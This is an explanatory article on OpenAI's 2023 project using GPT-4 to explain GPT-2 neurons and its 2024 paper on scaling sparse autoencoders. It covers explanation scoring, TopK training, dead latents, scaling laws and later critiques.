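# OpenAI's 2024 sparse autoencoder paper and the neuron-explanation project before it

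## Explaining neurons and the search for better units, May 2023 to March 2024

*Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, by Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), is an OpenAI paper about breaking a large language model's internal activity into parts that a person might be able to understand. It describes a method for training very large sparse autoencoders and proposes several ways to evaluate the results. Gao and colleagues used the method to train an autoencoder with 16 million units on GPT-4.

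In May 2023, thirteen months before the sparse autoencoder paper, an overlapping team at OpenAI tried the more direct approach of having GPT-4 write an explanation of each neuron in a model. Most of the explanations were poor, partly because of GPT-4's limits as an explainer, but probably also in large part because the neurons themselves were hard to explain. The 2024 paper makes most sense as an attempt to find better units to explain.

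### Neurons, the residual stream and latents

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next token. GPT-2 and GPT-4 are both transformers, which are built from a stack of layers. At every token, the model holds a long vector of numbers called the residual stream, which each layer reads from and adds to. Part of each layer, the multilayer perceptron (MLP), consists of neurons. A neuron computes a weighted sum of its inputs and applies a simple nonlinear function to get a single number, its activation at that token. GPT-2 XL, the 2019 model that OpenAI studied in 2023, has 48 layers with 6,400 neurons in each, or 307,200 in all.

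Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things, so an observer learns very little from knowing that one is active. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, a paper from the AI company Anthropic, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) describe a neuron in an image-recognition model that responds to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. In a small language model, they found one that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text.

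A leading hypothesis for why this happens is superposition. A layer may need to represent many more features than it has neurons. If each feature is rare, the model can give each one its own direction, meaning its own weighted combination of neurons, and let the directions overlap. Interference stays low because only a few features are present at any one token. Under this hypothesis, the layer does contain the features, but an observer who looks at one neuron at a time sees parts of many of them.

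A sparse autoencoder is a separate network used to find those directions. It converts a model's activations at one token into a much longer list of numbers, nearly all of them zero, and is trained to reconstruct the original activations from the few nonzero entries. The entries in the list are called latents. Since only a handful can be active at once, training pushes each latent towards some pattern that recurs in the data, and researchers hope that each pattern corresponds to a single feature. OpenAI's *Extracting concepts from GPT‑4* (2024), the plain-language announcement of the 2024 paper, gives the example of a latent that activates on phrases about things, especially people, being flawed. But training does not reward latents for being understandable, and there can be millions of them, too many to check by hand. Automatic explanation and scoring therefore matter as much for latents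 as for neurons.

### How GPT-4 explained a neuron and scored the explanation

Researchers had long studied neurons by looking at the text that activated them and guessing what it had in common. Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, used GPT-4 both to make the guesses and to check them. They ran GPT-2 XL, the subject model, on 50,000 text excerpts and, for each neuron, kept the 20 that activated it most strongly. They then showed GPT-4 some of these excerpts, with the neuron's activation beside each token, and GPT-4 wrote a short explanatory phrase such as "days of the week". Atkinson and Feucht (2024), in *Automated Interpretability*, course notes on the method, report that strongly activating excerpts gave better explanations than random ones.

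Then came the check. GPT-4 in a second role, as simulator, received the phrase and some fresh excerpts, with no sight of the real activations, and estimated the neuron's activation at every token. Given the phrase "medical terms", it ought to put high numbers at "nurse" and "ward" and zeros at "the" and "went". The explanation score is the correlation between the simulated activations $s_t$ and the real ones $a_t$, taken over all the tokens $t$ in the scoring excerpts:

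$$\text{score} = \frac{\sum_t (s_t-\bar{s})(a_t-\bar{a})}{\sqrt{\sum_t (s_t-\bar{s})^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_t (a_t-\bar{a})^2}}$$

A score of 1 means that the simulated and actual activations rise and fall together perfectly, and a score of 0 means that they have no linear relationship. Squaring the score gives the share of the variance that the simulation accounts for, so a score of 0.8 corresponds to 64%.

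Correlation was partly a matter of economy. The more demanding measure is the ablation score, which asks whether the simulated activations can stand in for the real ones while the model runs:

$$1-\frac{\mathbb{E}_x\left[\text{AvgJSD}\big(m(x,n=s(x))\,\|\,m(x)\big)\right]}{\mathbb{E}_x\left[\text{AvgJSD}\big(m(x,n=\mu)\,\|\,m(x)\big)\right]}$$

Here $m(x)$ is the subject model's next-token probabilities on a text $x$, and AvgJSD is the average distance between two such sets of probabilities. The numerator replaces the activations of neuron $n$ with the simulated values $s(x)$, and the denominator replaces them with the neuron's mean activation $\mu$. An explanation scores 1 if the simulated values leave the model's predictions unchanged, and 0 if they do no better than the mean. Running this for every neuron takes a lot of compute, and Atkinson and Feucht recount that the team found correlation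 a reasonable proxy and mostly used that. The team also confirmed that people tended to prefer the higher-scoring explanations, which made it less likely that GPT-4's explanations carried information to the simulator in a form people could not read.

An explanation's score depends heavily on which excerpts are used. Random excerpts are in principle the fairest test, because they show whether the explanation covers everything the neuron does. But most neurons activate rarely, so a small random sample may contain almost no activity to predict. A polysemantic neuron may also have no short explanation that covers everything it responds to. The team therefore also reported a "top-and-random" score, which uses five excerpts from the top of the neuron's activation range and five random ones. This is an easier test, which roughly measures whether the explanation can be used to distinguish text that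 strongly activates the neuron from text that does not.

A high top-and-random score is sometimes too easy to get. *autointerpretation finds sparse coding beats alternatives*, a post from the summer of 2023, describes directions in a small model's residual stream whose activations stay high throughout any passage full of numbers. The explanation "numeric values, sequences, and lists" separates such passages from random text, so it gets a high top-and-random score, but it predicts almost nothing about which tokens inside the passage have the higher activations.

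### What the scores showed

OpenAI released explanations and scores for all 307,200 neurons. Over 1,000 neurons had explanations scoring at least 0.8, but OpenAI acknowledged that the "vast majority" scored poorly and that most of the well-explained neurons were "not very interesting". *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*, an Alignment Forum post, reports that explanations captured more than half the variance for 5,203 neurons, or 1.7% of the total.

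Scores also fell from the early layers to the later ones, and they fell steeply as the subject model grew. This was a problem because the project aimed to understand the largest models. OpenAI suspected that the two trends were related and that the later layers, being harder to explain, might account for the poor results in larger models.

Average scores rose slowly with the capability of the explaining model. They also rose when GPT-4 generated possible counterexamples and revised its explanation after seeing how the neuron responded to them. People still wrote better explanations than GPT-4 did, so there was room to improve. But OpenAI acknowledged that no short phrase might describe some neurons, either because they are highly polysemantic or because they represent a concept people have no word for. The explanations also covered only what activates a neuron, not its effects. A neuron that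 activates on full stops might help later layers predict a capital letter, or it might help count sentences, and the explanation "full stops" would score equally well in both cases.

### Testing the best explanations

In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) tested the neuron explanations that seemed to be right. They counted about 1,700 that scored at least 0.8, drew 300 at random, and treated each one as a claim that the neuron activates on everything the explanation describes and on nothing else.

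The researchers tested each explanation in two ways. First, GPT-3.5 listed 20 words or phrases that fit the explanation and put them into sentences, and the researchers checked whether the neuron activated on them. Second, they searched a large corpus for tokens that did activate the neuron and asked GPT-3.5 whether the explanation covered them. Precision, the share of predicted activations that were real, was 0.64. Recall, the share of real activations that the explanation predicted, was 0.50. The neuron explained as "days of the week" activated on "Wednesday" in one test sentence but not on "Thursday" in another, and it also activated somewhere in a sentence about Philadelphia and the Declaration of Independence. Within this top group, the correlation between the explanation score and F1, which combines precision and recall, was −0.1, so explanations with higher scores did not do better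 on these tests.

Huang and colleagues use a small calculation to show how an explanation can be half wrong and still score perfectly. If a neuron activates only on "2000" and GPT-4 explains it as "the years 2000 and 2001", the error lowers the score only if "2001" appears in the scoring text. The top excerpts will all contain "2000", so "2001" would have to appear in one of the five random excerpts. If a fraction $p$ of the corpus contains "2001", the chance of that is $1-(1-p)^5$, or roughly $5p$, which is tiny for any particular year.

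The test is somewhat harsh on recall, because it counts any activation above zero, however faint, while OpenAI had only asked GPT-4 to describe a neuron's strong activations. Precision doesn't have this problem, because if an explanation says a neuron responds to days of the week and the neuron doesn't activate at all on "Thursday", the explanation is wrong.

Their other test examined whether neurons affect the model's output in the way their explanations suggest. They gave GPT-2 XL prompts such as "The year after 2023 is", replaced a neuron's activation with the value it takes when the prompt says 2000, and checked whether the answer changed to 2001. They did this for groups of neurons whose explanations mentioned numbers, verbs, times or places, using two tasks for each concept. On most tasks, neurons picked by explanation score had about as much effect as neurons picked at random, though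 those picked by explanations about numbers had more. Neurons picked because their activations tracked the relevant tokens had far more effect than either group, so the layers did contain neurons that affected the answers. The researchers could not change the model's behaviour in the expected way through a single neuron on any task. Huang and colleagues accept that a handful of templates cannot rule out an effect on some other task, but they concluded that individual neurons are not the best unit of analysis. They thank William Saunders and Henk Tillman, two of the 2023 authors, for discussing the tests with them.

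### Looking for directions instead

Bills and colleagues had their own reasons to consider units other than neurons. In one of the 2023 experiments, Leo Gao, later the lead author of the 2024 paper, varied the unit instead of keeping it fixed. A neuron is one direction in a layer's activation space, with all its weight on a single coordinate. If $h_t$ is the vector of the layer's activations at token $t$, any other vector $\theta$ also defines a unit, with activation $\theta\cdot h_t$.

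Gao's procedure starts with a random direction $\theta$. GPT-4 explains the direction from the text excerpts that activate it most, then simulates its activations from the explanation, as it does for a neuron. Holding the simulated activations fixed makes the score a smooth function of $\theta$, so gradient steps can turn $\theta$ to match them more closely. GPT-4 then explains the new direction, and the cycle repeats.

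Atkinson and Feucht reported that directions optimised this way in layer 10 had an average top-and-random score of 0.718, compared with 0.147 for the average neuron in that layer. The average optimised direction scored higher than about 98.5% of the neurons that the original method had covered.

Some of that gap is to be expected, because the procedure optimises the same score it reports. A high score also does not show that the model uses the direction, and explainable directions found one by one may not together account for what the layer does. Still, the experiment showed that GPT-4 could explain some directions in layer 10 quite well, but not most of the layer's neurons. This suggests that the explainer was not the whole problem.

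Another approach was to change the subject model so that its neurons would be easier to interpret. OpenAI reported that training models with different activation functions raised explanation scores. Anthropic's researchers went further with a related idea, training language models to have sparse activations, but dropped it. Bricken and colleagues illustrate the reason with a single neuron that is either on or off. Suppose the text contains four equally common features, each of which calls for a different next token. If the neuron responds to only one feature, the model predicts that token perfectly a quarter of the time and otherwise guesses among three, for an average loss of $\tfrac{3}{4}\ln 3\approx 0.8$. If the neuron responds to two of the four, the model always guesses between two tokens, and the loss is $\ln 2\approx 0.7$. The polysemantic neuron gives the lower loss even though there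 is no superposition. Forcing activations to be sparse while a language model trains will therefore not reliably produce neurons that each respond to one feature. An autoencoder trained afterwards on a finished model has a different objective and is not subject to this particular pressure.

### The first explanation scores for latents

In the summer of 2023, researchers outside OpenAI began applying the company's scoring method to the latents of sparse autoencoders. The post with the number-filled passages has some of the earliest results, from Pythia-70M, a small open model. In an MLP layer, the latents scored higher than the neurons. In the residual stream, the latents' top-and-random scores were no better than those of the raw coordinates, but the latents scored higher when the top excerpts and the random excerpts were scored separately. A mediocre score can be the explainer's fault. GPT-4's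 explanation of one MLP latent mentioned only the dollar sign and scored 0.38, but the latent also activated on the pound and euro signs.

Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023) made the comparison more systematic in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*. They compared 150 latents per layer of the residual stream with raw coordinates, random directions and the directions found by two standard statistical methods, principal and independent component analysis. GPT-4 wrote the explanations, but GPT-3.5 simulated the activations because OpenAI's public API did not provide GPT-4's token probabilities, which scoring requires. The latents scored much higher than the alternatives in the early layers, but were about level with independent component analysis by layer 4 and had almost no advantage in the last layer. Not all the latents were easy to explain; the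 first five listed for layer 1 scored 0.33, −0.11, 0.55, 0.57 and 0.19.

Results on MLP layers were mixed. Many latents scored higher than the neurons, but large numbers of them were dead, meaning they never activated anywhere in the corpus. In an autoencoder with twice as many latents as neurons, fewer than half might be active enough to score. The autoencoder's reconstructions also lost information. Replacing the residual stream at layer 2 of Pythia-70M with its reconstruction raised the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, from 25 to 40. OpenAI's team was familiar with this work. Cunningham and colleagues thank Jeff Wu, Tillman and three other members for discussing the experiments, and Gao for comments on a draft.

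A month later Bricken and colleagues published their study of a one-layer transformer with 512 neurons, which mainly used an autoencoder with 4,096 latents. They trusted human judgement over any automatic score, so one author rated a mixture of latents and neurons without knowing which was which, judging both weak and strong activations. The median neuron scored 0, meaning the rater could not form a hypothesis about it. The median latent scored 12, and any score above 8 counted as quite interpretable.

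Bricken and colleagues also had Claude, Anthropic's model, write explanations and predict activations. Where OpenAI's method used a mixture of top and random excerpts, they sampled the whole range of activation strengths, because for a unit that is almost always off, the mixture mainly tests whether the simulator can tell a large activation from zero. Claude's explanations still predicted the activations of latents significantly better than those of neurons. They also predicted downstream effects better. Given an explanation, Claude could pick out the tokens that a latent makes more likely 74% of the time, compared with 58% for neurons and 50% for guessing.

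A later result casts doubt on one of their controls. They trained an autoencoder on a copy of the model with shuffled weights to test whether latents reflect what a model has learned or merely patterns in the text. It produced many latents for single tokens and others that they could make little sense of. They took this as evidence that training had given the real model richer structure. But *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) reports that latents from transformers with random weights can receive automatic scores surprisingly close to those from trained ones. Latents still have an advantage over neurons, but the scores alone cannot establish that a latent reflects the model's computation and not just the text the model processes.

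### From one project to the next

In March 2024 OpenAI's Superalignment team, which worked on controlling AI systems more capable than people, released *Transformer Debugger*, a tool for investigating why a small language model produced one token and not another. The tool identifies the neurons, attention heads (the parts of a layer that move information between tokens) and autoencoder latents that contributed to the choice, and shows an automatically generated explanation of what activates each. A user can trace the connections between them, or switch one off and see how the output changes. The demonstrations used GPT-2 small. The tool partly addressed a gap that OpenAI had named in 2023, when its explanations covered what activates a neuron but not what effect the neuron then has.

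Six of the 2024 paper's nine authors also co-wrote the 2023 paper. Both papers include contribution statements. The 2024 paper's statement appears in the version published at the ICLR conference (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025).

| Author | In 2023 | In 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Leo Gao | Conceived and ran direction finding; found the "don't stop" neuron and first noticed that explanations were too broad | Wrote the training code; ran most scaling and architecture experiments; designed the metric that looks for known features |
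| Henk Tillman | Ran the experiments on revising explanations; built "neuron puzzles", a test of the explainer | Worked on Neuron to Graph, a cheaper way to explain latents, and on scoring explanations with language models |
| Jeff Wu | Built the ablation tools; ran the activation-function experiments; led the project with Saunders | Studied the effects of ablating latents; built the website for viewing them; managed the core researchers |
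| Gabriel Goh | Suggested the sparse activation function | Suggested TopK, the rule that keeps only the k largest latents |
| Jan Leike | Managed team members, with Wu | Led the Superalignment team, with Sutskever |
| Ilya Sutskever | Contributed ideas that influenced the project's direction | Led the Superalignment team, with Leike |

Of the other three, Tom Dupré la Tour had worked on Transformer Debugger, and Rajan Troll had supplied the human baseline for Tillman's puzzles in 2023. Alec Radford did not work on the earlier paper.

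Nick Cammarata had the original idea of asking GPT-4 to explain neurons, Saunders devised the simulation and scoring, and Steven Bills and Dan Mossing ran the experiments that determined the prompts. None of the four is an author on the 2024 paper. Its first author is the person who had earlier searched for better directions.

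## How the autoencoders were trained and scaled, June 2024

Gao and colleagues started from the kind of sparse autoencoder that Bricken and colleagues had trained on a one-layer transformer, and tried to make it work on GPT-4. The usual method of keeping the latents sparse distorted their activations and was hard to tune. In large autoencoders, most of the latents could also stop activating during training. Most of the 2024 recipe addresses one of these two problems.

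### The older design and its penalty

The older autoencoder takes a vector $x$ of activations from the subject model and computes

$$z=\text{ReLU}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x-b_{\text{pre}})+b_{\text{enc}}\big),\qquad \hat{x}=W_{\text{dec}}\,z+b_{\text{pre}}$$

The first equation is the encoder. Each latent has its own row of $W_{\text{enc}}$, and its activation in $z$ depends on how far $x$ points along that row. ReLU replaces negative results with zero. The second equation is the decoder. Each latent has a column of $W_{\text{dec}}$, which is its direction in the subject model's activation space. The decoder multiplies each direction by its latent's activation and adds the results to produce the reconstruction $\hat{x}$. The $b$ terms are learned offsets.

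Training minimises

$$\mathcal{L}=\|x-\hat{x}\|_2^2+\lambda\|z\|_1$$

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second, the L1 penalty, is the sum of the activations multiplied by a constant $\lambda$. Researchers want to limit the number of active latents, known as L0, but this count changes in jumps and provides no gradient for training, so they use the sum of the activations as a workable substitute.

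The L1 penalty makes every strong activation too small, a problem called activation shrinkage. Suppose a single latent's direction has length 1 and the best reconstruction needs an activation of 3. The loss is then $(3-z)^2+\lambda z$, which is lowest at $z=3-\lambda/2$. With $\lambda=0.4$, the activation is 2.8 instead of 3. The same penalty reduces an activation of 0.1 to zero, which is the intended effect.

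The constant $\lambda$ also needs tuning, because nobody can tell in advance how many latents a given value will leave active. Researchers have to train several autoencoders and count. Gao and colleagues tried five values of $\lambda$ and four learning rates for their own ReLU baseline. Training can also reduce the penalty without making the activations sparser, by shrinking the activations and lengthening the decoder's directions to compensate. To prevent this, researchers have to rescale the directions to length 1 after every step or include their length in the penalty.

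### Keeping the k largest

Gao and colleagues replaced the penalty with a rule that Alireza Makhzani and Brendan Frey had proposed in 2013. The encoder keeps the $k$ largest latents and sets the rest to zero:

$$z=\text{TopK}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x-b_{\text{pre}})\big),\qquad \mathcal{L}=\|x-\hat{x}\|_2^2$$

The decoder stays the same. The loss is now reconstruction error alone, and the researcher simply chooses the number of active latents.

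Here is a toy case with four latents and $k=2$. The input is $x=(1,3,2)$, the offset is zero, and each latent uses the same direction for encoding and decoding.

| Latent | Direction | Encoder output | After TopK |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0, 1, 0) | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| 2 | (0.6, 0, 0.8) | 2.2 | 2.2 |
| 3 | (0, 0, 1) | 2.0 | 0 |
| 4 | (−0.8, 0, 0.6) | 0.4 | 0 |

The encoder output is the product of the direction and the input; for latent 2 it is $0.6\times1+0.8\times2=2.2$. Latents 1 and 2 survive, and the decoder adds up their contributions:

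$$\hat{x}=3.0\,(0,1,0)+2.2\,(0.6,0,0.8)=(1.32,\;3,\;1.76)$$

The remaining error is $x-\hat{x}=(-0.32,\,0,\,0.24)$, and the loss is $0.32^2+0.24^2=0.16$. Nothing in the loss pulls the 3.0 or the 2.2 towards zero.

To test whether TopK prevents shrinkage in practice, Gao and colleagues took trained autoencoders, kept the same latents active on each input, and searched for the activation values that gave the best reconstruction. These values were higher on average than the encoder's own in ReLU autoencoders, but not in TopK autoencoders. Correcting the values closed only part of the gap in reconstruction error between the two designs, so TopK must have another advantage, presumably in which latents it selects.

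With 32,768 latents, TopK autoencoders reconstructed activations better than ReLU autoencoders at the same sparsity, and about as well as Gated autoencoders, which select the active latents and set their values separately. TopK's advantage over ReLU grew with the number of latents.

### The same number for every token

TopK uses exactly $k$ latents for every token, whether the token is a comma or a key step in a proof. Gao and colleagues called this "likely suboptimal" and would have preferred to fix only the average number of latents. They also found that autoencoders overfit to the chosen $k$. When they kept more latents at test time than in training, the error improved slightly at first and then became much worse. Adding a second loss term, computed with $4k$ latents and weighted by one-eighth, largely fixed this, although reconstruction at $k$ got slightly worse.

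Bussmann, Leask and Nanda (2024), in *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders*, directly fixed the average number of active latents per token. For a batch of $B$ tokens, their method keeps the $B\times k$ largest activations in the whole batch, so some tokens get more than $k$ latents and others fewer. Since a token's latents should not depend on the other tokens in the batch, the trained autoencoder instead uses a fixed threshold, estimated from the smallest activations kept in a number of batches.

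On GPT-2 small and Google's open model Gemma 2 2B, BatchTopK generally reconstructed activations better than TopK with the same average number of active latents. BatchTopK activated as few as one latent on some tokens and more than 80 on others. Most of the tokens with very few active latents were the marker that opens a text, where there is little to represent. Bussmann and colleagues did not test whether BatchTopK's latents were easier to understand than TopK's.

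With BatchTopK, rare latents with very large activations can crowd out more informative ones with smaller activations. Oozeer, Prakash and colleagues (2025) call this an "activation lottery" in *Distribution-Aware Feature Selection for SAEs*. *SoftSAE* (2026) proposes learning how many latents each input needs.

The choice of $k$ may also affect more than reconstruction. *Sparse but Wrong* (2025) describes a toy model whose true features are known, with 11 of them active at a time. An autoencoder with 11 active latents learned the features exactly. One with 18 still got many right, but in one with only 5, every latent mixed several correlated features. No one knows the right number for a real language model, and it probably differs from token to token. A latent can also narrowly miss the top $k$, as latent 3 did by 0.2 in the earlier toy example. *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity* (2026)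 points out that TopK can switch a latent off when the evidence for it hasn't changed, simply because other latents now have higher activations, so a zero doesn't always mean the concept is absent.

### Dead latents

A latent outside the top $k$ contributes nothing to the reconstruction, so the main loss does not adjust it on that token. A latent that never makes the top $k$ is never adjusted and may stay inactive for good. Gao and colleagues counted a latent as dead after 10 million tokens without activating. In their tests with 2 million latents on GPT-2 small, up to 90% died without countermeasures. Dead latents waste computation and make the reconstruction worse.

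Their first remedy was to initialize the encoder as the transpose of the decoder, as in the toy case, so that each latent initially responds to the same direction it adds to the reconstruction. The two sets of weights can then diverge during training.

The second was an auxiliary loss, which they called AuxK. After the main reconstruction, there is some error left over, $e=x-\hat{x}$. AuxK takes the dead latents with the largest encoder outputs, typically 512 of them, and uses them to build a reconstruction $\hat{e}$ of that error. The full loss becomes

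$$\|x-\hat{x}\|_2^2+\tfrac{1}{32}\,\|e-\hat{e}\|_2^2$$

In the toy case, the leftover error $(-0.32,0,0.24)$ is exactly 0.4 times the direction of latent 4. If latent 4 were dead, it would already point in the right direction, so the auxiliary loss on this input would be zero. A dead latent pointing elsewhere would get a gradient that turned it towards the error. Over many inputs, dead latents move towards whatever the active ones fail to capture, until some activate strongly enough to be among the top $k$. The auxiliary loss adds only about 10% to the computation.

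With both remedies, 7% of the latents in the 16-million-latent autoencoder were dead. Two weeks before OpenAI's paper, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) had described three autoencoders trained on Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet in *Scaling Monosemanticity*. About 2% of the latents were dead in the autoencoder with 1 million, 35% in the one with 4 million and 65% in the one with 34 million. The largest had about 12 million live latents, compared with about 15 million in OpenAI's, which was about half the size.

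The comparison was not controlled, because the subject models, layers and training budgets all differed, and Templeton and colleagues used a ReLU autoencoder with an L1 penalty. TopK probably does not explain why OpenAI's autoencoders had few dead latents, since OpenAI's own ReLU baselines, most of which periodically reset their dead latents, had about as few or fewer. In the tests on GPT-2 small, most of the reduction in dead latents came from combining the auxiliary loss with the matched starting weights.

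According to *Size Doesn't Matter* (2026), all the major public recipes its authors know of still include the auxiliary loss or an equivalent. When they turned it off for a standard autoencoder on Qwen3-8B, an open Chinese model, between 61% and 83% of the latents died, depending on the layer. The loss doesn't prevent all dead latents, though. *SynthSAEBench* (2026), a benchmark built on artificial data, still finds them when very few latents can be active at once. Many of these do activate, but too rarely to count as alive.

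### The GPT-4 run

Gao and colleagues took activations from the residual stream five-sixths of the way through GPT-4. They wanted a layer late enough to contain many features but not yet specialised for predicting the next token. Each text was 64 tokens long, which they admit may be too short to show GPT-4's most interesting behaviour. They centred each activation vector and scaled it to length 1 before passing it to the autoencoder, which they trained on 40 billion tokens.

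An autoencoder with 16 million latents is too big for one processor, so OpenAI split it into 512 parts. Finding the largest latents overall required the parts to exchange their leading candidates at every step. Once the encoder has computed all 16 million outputs, only the $k$ largest are kept and the rest are set to zero. Custom code that skipped the zeros cut the remaining computation by up to a factor of six in theory. At the largest sizes, a naive implementation could be ten times slower than OpenAI's.

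OpenAI ran out of compute before its largest autoencoder, with 16 million latents, converged, meaning before further training would have stopped improving it. In the smaller GPT-4 runs, the number of tokens needed for convergence grew roughly as $n^{0.65}$, where $n$ is the number of latents. If that trend held, going from 131,072 latents to 16 million, or 128 times as many, would take about 23 times as many tokens. Compute is proportional to latents multiplied by tokens, so it would increase roughly 3,000-fold. The largest autoencoder is therefore missing from the main series of converged runs, and when its reconstructions replaced GPT-4's real activations, GPT-4 became markedly worse at predicting text.

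Few later autoencoders are as large as OpenAI's largest. *SAE Interprets MoE* (November 2026) still uses TopK, with 1,048,576 latents at each of three layers of the open model Qwen3-30B-A3B.

### The scaling laws

A scaling law is a formula, fitted to a series of training runs, for how error falls as some resource grows. The error here is normalized MSE, which is 0 when the reconstruction is perfect and 1 when it is no better than always predicting the mean activation.

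The first law concerns compute. If $C$ is the compute spent on the autoencoder, as a fraction of what it took to pretrain GPT-4, then the lowest error that Gao and colleagues could reach was about

$$L(C)=0.09+0.056\,C^{-0.084}$$

Ten times the compute cuts the second term by about 18%. The smallest autoencoders did not fit the curve. Templeton and colleagues also found an approximate power law in compute, though their loss included the L1 penalty.

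Gao and colleagues had doubts about using this law as a guide. The lowest loss for a given amount of compute is a sensible target for a language model, because people mostly care about its predictions. But what they care about in an autoencoder is the latents, and the reconstruction is only a means of getting them. A larger autoencoder also has more latents to choose its $k$ from, so it reaches a lower error more easily, whether or not its latents are better.

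They therefore also trained autoencoders to convergence, and fitted a joint law for the number of latents $n$ and the number active $k$:

$$L(n,k)=e^{-0.50+0.26\ln k-0.017\ln n-0.042\ln k\,\ln n}+e^{-1.32-0.085\ln k}$$

At $k=32$ this simplifies to

$$L(n,32)\approx 1.49\,n^{-0.163}+0.20$$

With 2,048 latents, the first term is 0.43 and the total is 0.63. With 131,072 latents, the first term is 0.22 and the total is 0.42. Using 64 times as many latents therefore roughly halves the first term, while the constant stays at 0.20. Allowing more active latents reduces both terms. At $k=128$, the exponent steepens to about 0.22 and the constant falls to 0.18, giving totals of about 0.57 with 2,048 latents and 0.34 with 131,072.

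The law holds only while $k$ is small compared with the length of the activation vector. In GPT-2 small, where that length is 768, the trends had already deviated from the law by $k=512$. Many latents were also active on a large share of tokens, so they were no longer sparse as intended.

### The error that more latents do not remove

Gao and colleagues did not expect the constant term, but the formulas fitted the data much better with it than without. A language model's loss has a floor because text is partly unpredictable, whereas an autoencoder's input is the same activation vector it has to reproduce. With enough latents, it could have one for practically every possible activation vector and reconstruct any of them with $k=1$, though it would then be useless despite its low error.

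The OpenAI researchers say they do not fully understand the constant error term in their scaling law, but they tentatively suggest that activations mix components with plenty of structure for latents to capture and components with very little. When they trained autoencoders on random noise with 768 dimensions, they got an exponent of −0.04, compared with about −0.26 for real activations from GPT-2 small. At −0.04, halving the error would take about 33 million times as many latents. If part of GPT-4's activations behaves like this noise, the error from that part would look constant over any testable range.

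Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, started from the constant and examined the error itself, mostly in Gemma 2. They found that a linear function of the original activation could predict about half of the error vector. This linear part shrank as autoencoders grew. At a fixed sparsity, the nonlinear part stayed roughly constant in the middle layers they studied, even with many times more latents. New autoencoders trained on the nonlinear part reconstructed it less well and produced less interpretable latents. These results fit the idea that some of the error differs in kind from features still to be learned, though it is an extrapolation to say that this error stays constant at still larger sizes.

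A more specific proposal is that activations lie on curved surfaces, which a sum of a few straight directions can only approximate. In *The Geometric Wall*, Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues (2026) refitted a version of OpenAI's scaling law to 844 public autoencoders covering all 68 layers of two Gemma 2 models. The exponent varied a lot from layer to layer, and their measures of curvature predicted most of the variation. In a controlled test on 150 artificial surfaces, a surface's number of dimensions mainly determined how fast error fell with more latents, while its curvature mainly determined how much error remained in the largest autoencoders. Autoencoders reconstructed flat surfaces almost perfectly.

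This limits how far OpenAI's constants generalise. In the Gemma models, the exponent was low in the middle layers and peaked about five-sixths of the way through, coming within about 0.03 of OpenAI's value for GPT-4. If GPT-4 is similar, OpenAI fitted its law at one of the more favourable depths. The evidence on the floor is weaker. Zaher and colleagues could estimate a floor at only six layers, because most layers had autoencoders of just two sizes. The larger autoencoders also had different training budgets from the smaller ones.

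### Whether more latents mean more features

The 2023 project had found that explanation scores fell as the subject model grew. The 2024 paper trained autoencoders on a family of models built like GPT-4, with $k$ held at 32. Larger subject models were harder here too, because they needed more latents to reach the same error and adding latents reduced the error more slowly. OpenAI suggested that mapping all the concepts in a frontier model might take billions or trillions of features.

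That projection depends on extra latents going to new features. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (Michaud, Gorton and McGrath, 2025) describes how this could fail. If every feature is a single direction that is either present or absent, one latent is enough for each, and a growing autoencoder learns features in order of frequency. But some features may be manifolds, continuous families of directions such as the points of a circle. An autoencoder can then keep lowering its error by adding latents that each cover a shorter arc of the circle. If the circular feature occurs often enough, this may reduce the loss more than learning a rare new feature would.

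In their model, the frequency of the $i$-th most common feature falls as $i^{-(1+a)}$, and the error on a feature with $m$ latents falls as $m^{-b}$. If $a<b$, the number of features found grows in proportion to the number of latents $N$. If $b<a$, it grows only as $N^{(1+b)/(1+a)}$. With $a=0.5$ and $b=0.05$, ten times the latents would find only about five times as many features. In one simulation with a single manifold among otherwise simple features, an autoencoder with 100 million latents found just 3 million features. Total error follows a smooth power law in both cases, so researchers cannot tell from a clean scaling law which case applies.

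Michaud and colleagues leave open whether real autoencoders behave this way, but most of their evidence suggests that the problem is not severe. The endless tiling appeared on artificial spheres where every point was the same distance from the centre. When they let the distance vary, as it would if a feature could be present more or less strongly, the autoencoders stopped benefiting from extra latents after about two per dimension. Heavy tiling should also leave many latents pointing in nearly the same direction, but they found few such latents in the Gemma 2 autoencoders they examined. They did not run this check on OpenAI's 16-million-latent autoencoder.

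## How the latents were judged, and what became of the explanation score

A low reconstruction error does not make latents understandable, so Gao and colleagues needed other ways to judge them. They mostly set aside the explanation score from 2023, which several of them had helped to build, because an explanation could get a high score while being much too broad.

### The trouble with "stop"

"Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders" gives the example of a unit from the 2023 project that activates at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop". The explanation "stop" scores well, even though the unit is inactive at most uses of the word.

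An example with invented counts shows how this happens. Suppose "stop" appears 100 times in a million tokens of text: 6 times after "don't", 4 times after "can't" and 90 times elsewhere. The unit activates only on the 10 that follow "don't" or "can't", always with the same strength. The scoring text is the 2023 mixture of five top excerpts and five random ones, here 64 tokens each. The top excerpts contain "don't stop" three times and "can't stop" twice. The random excerpts contain no "stop", which is the usual result because the chance of finding one in 320 tokens is about 3%.

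| Explanation | Precision, full text | Recall, full text | Score on the ten excerpts | Score on the full text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "stop" | 0.10 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.32 |
| "stop" after "don't" | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.77 | 0.77 |

The broad explanation scores higher on the ten excerpts, but on the full text nine in ten of its predictions are wrong and the narrow explanation is much better. As with Huang and colleagues' example of the years 2000 and 2001, false predictions rarely occur in the scoring text, so they rarely lower the score. Missed activations nearly always lower it, because the top excerpts contain the unit's strongest activations.

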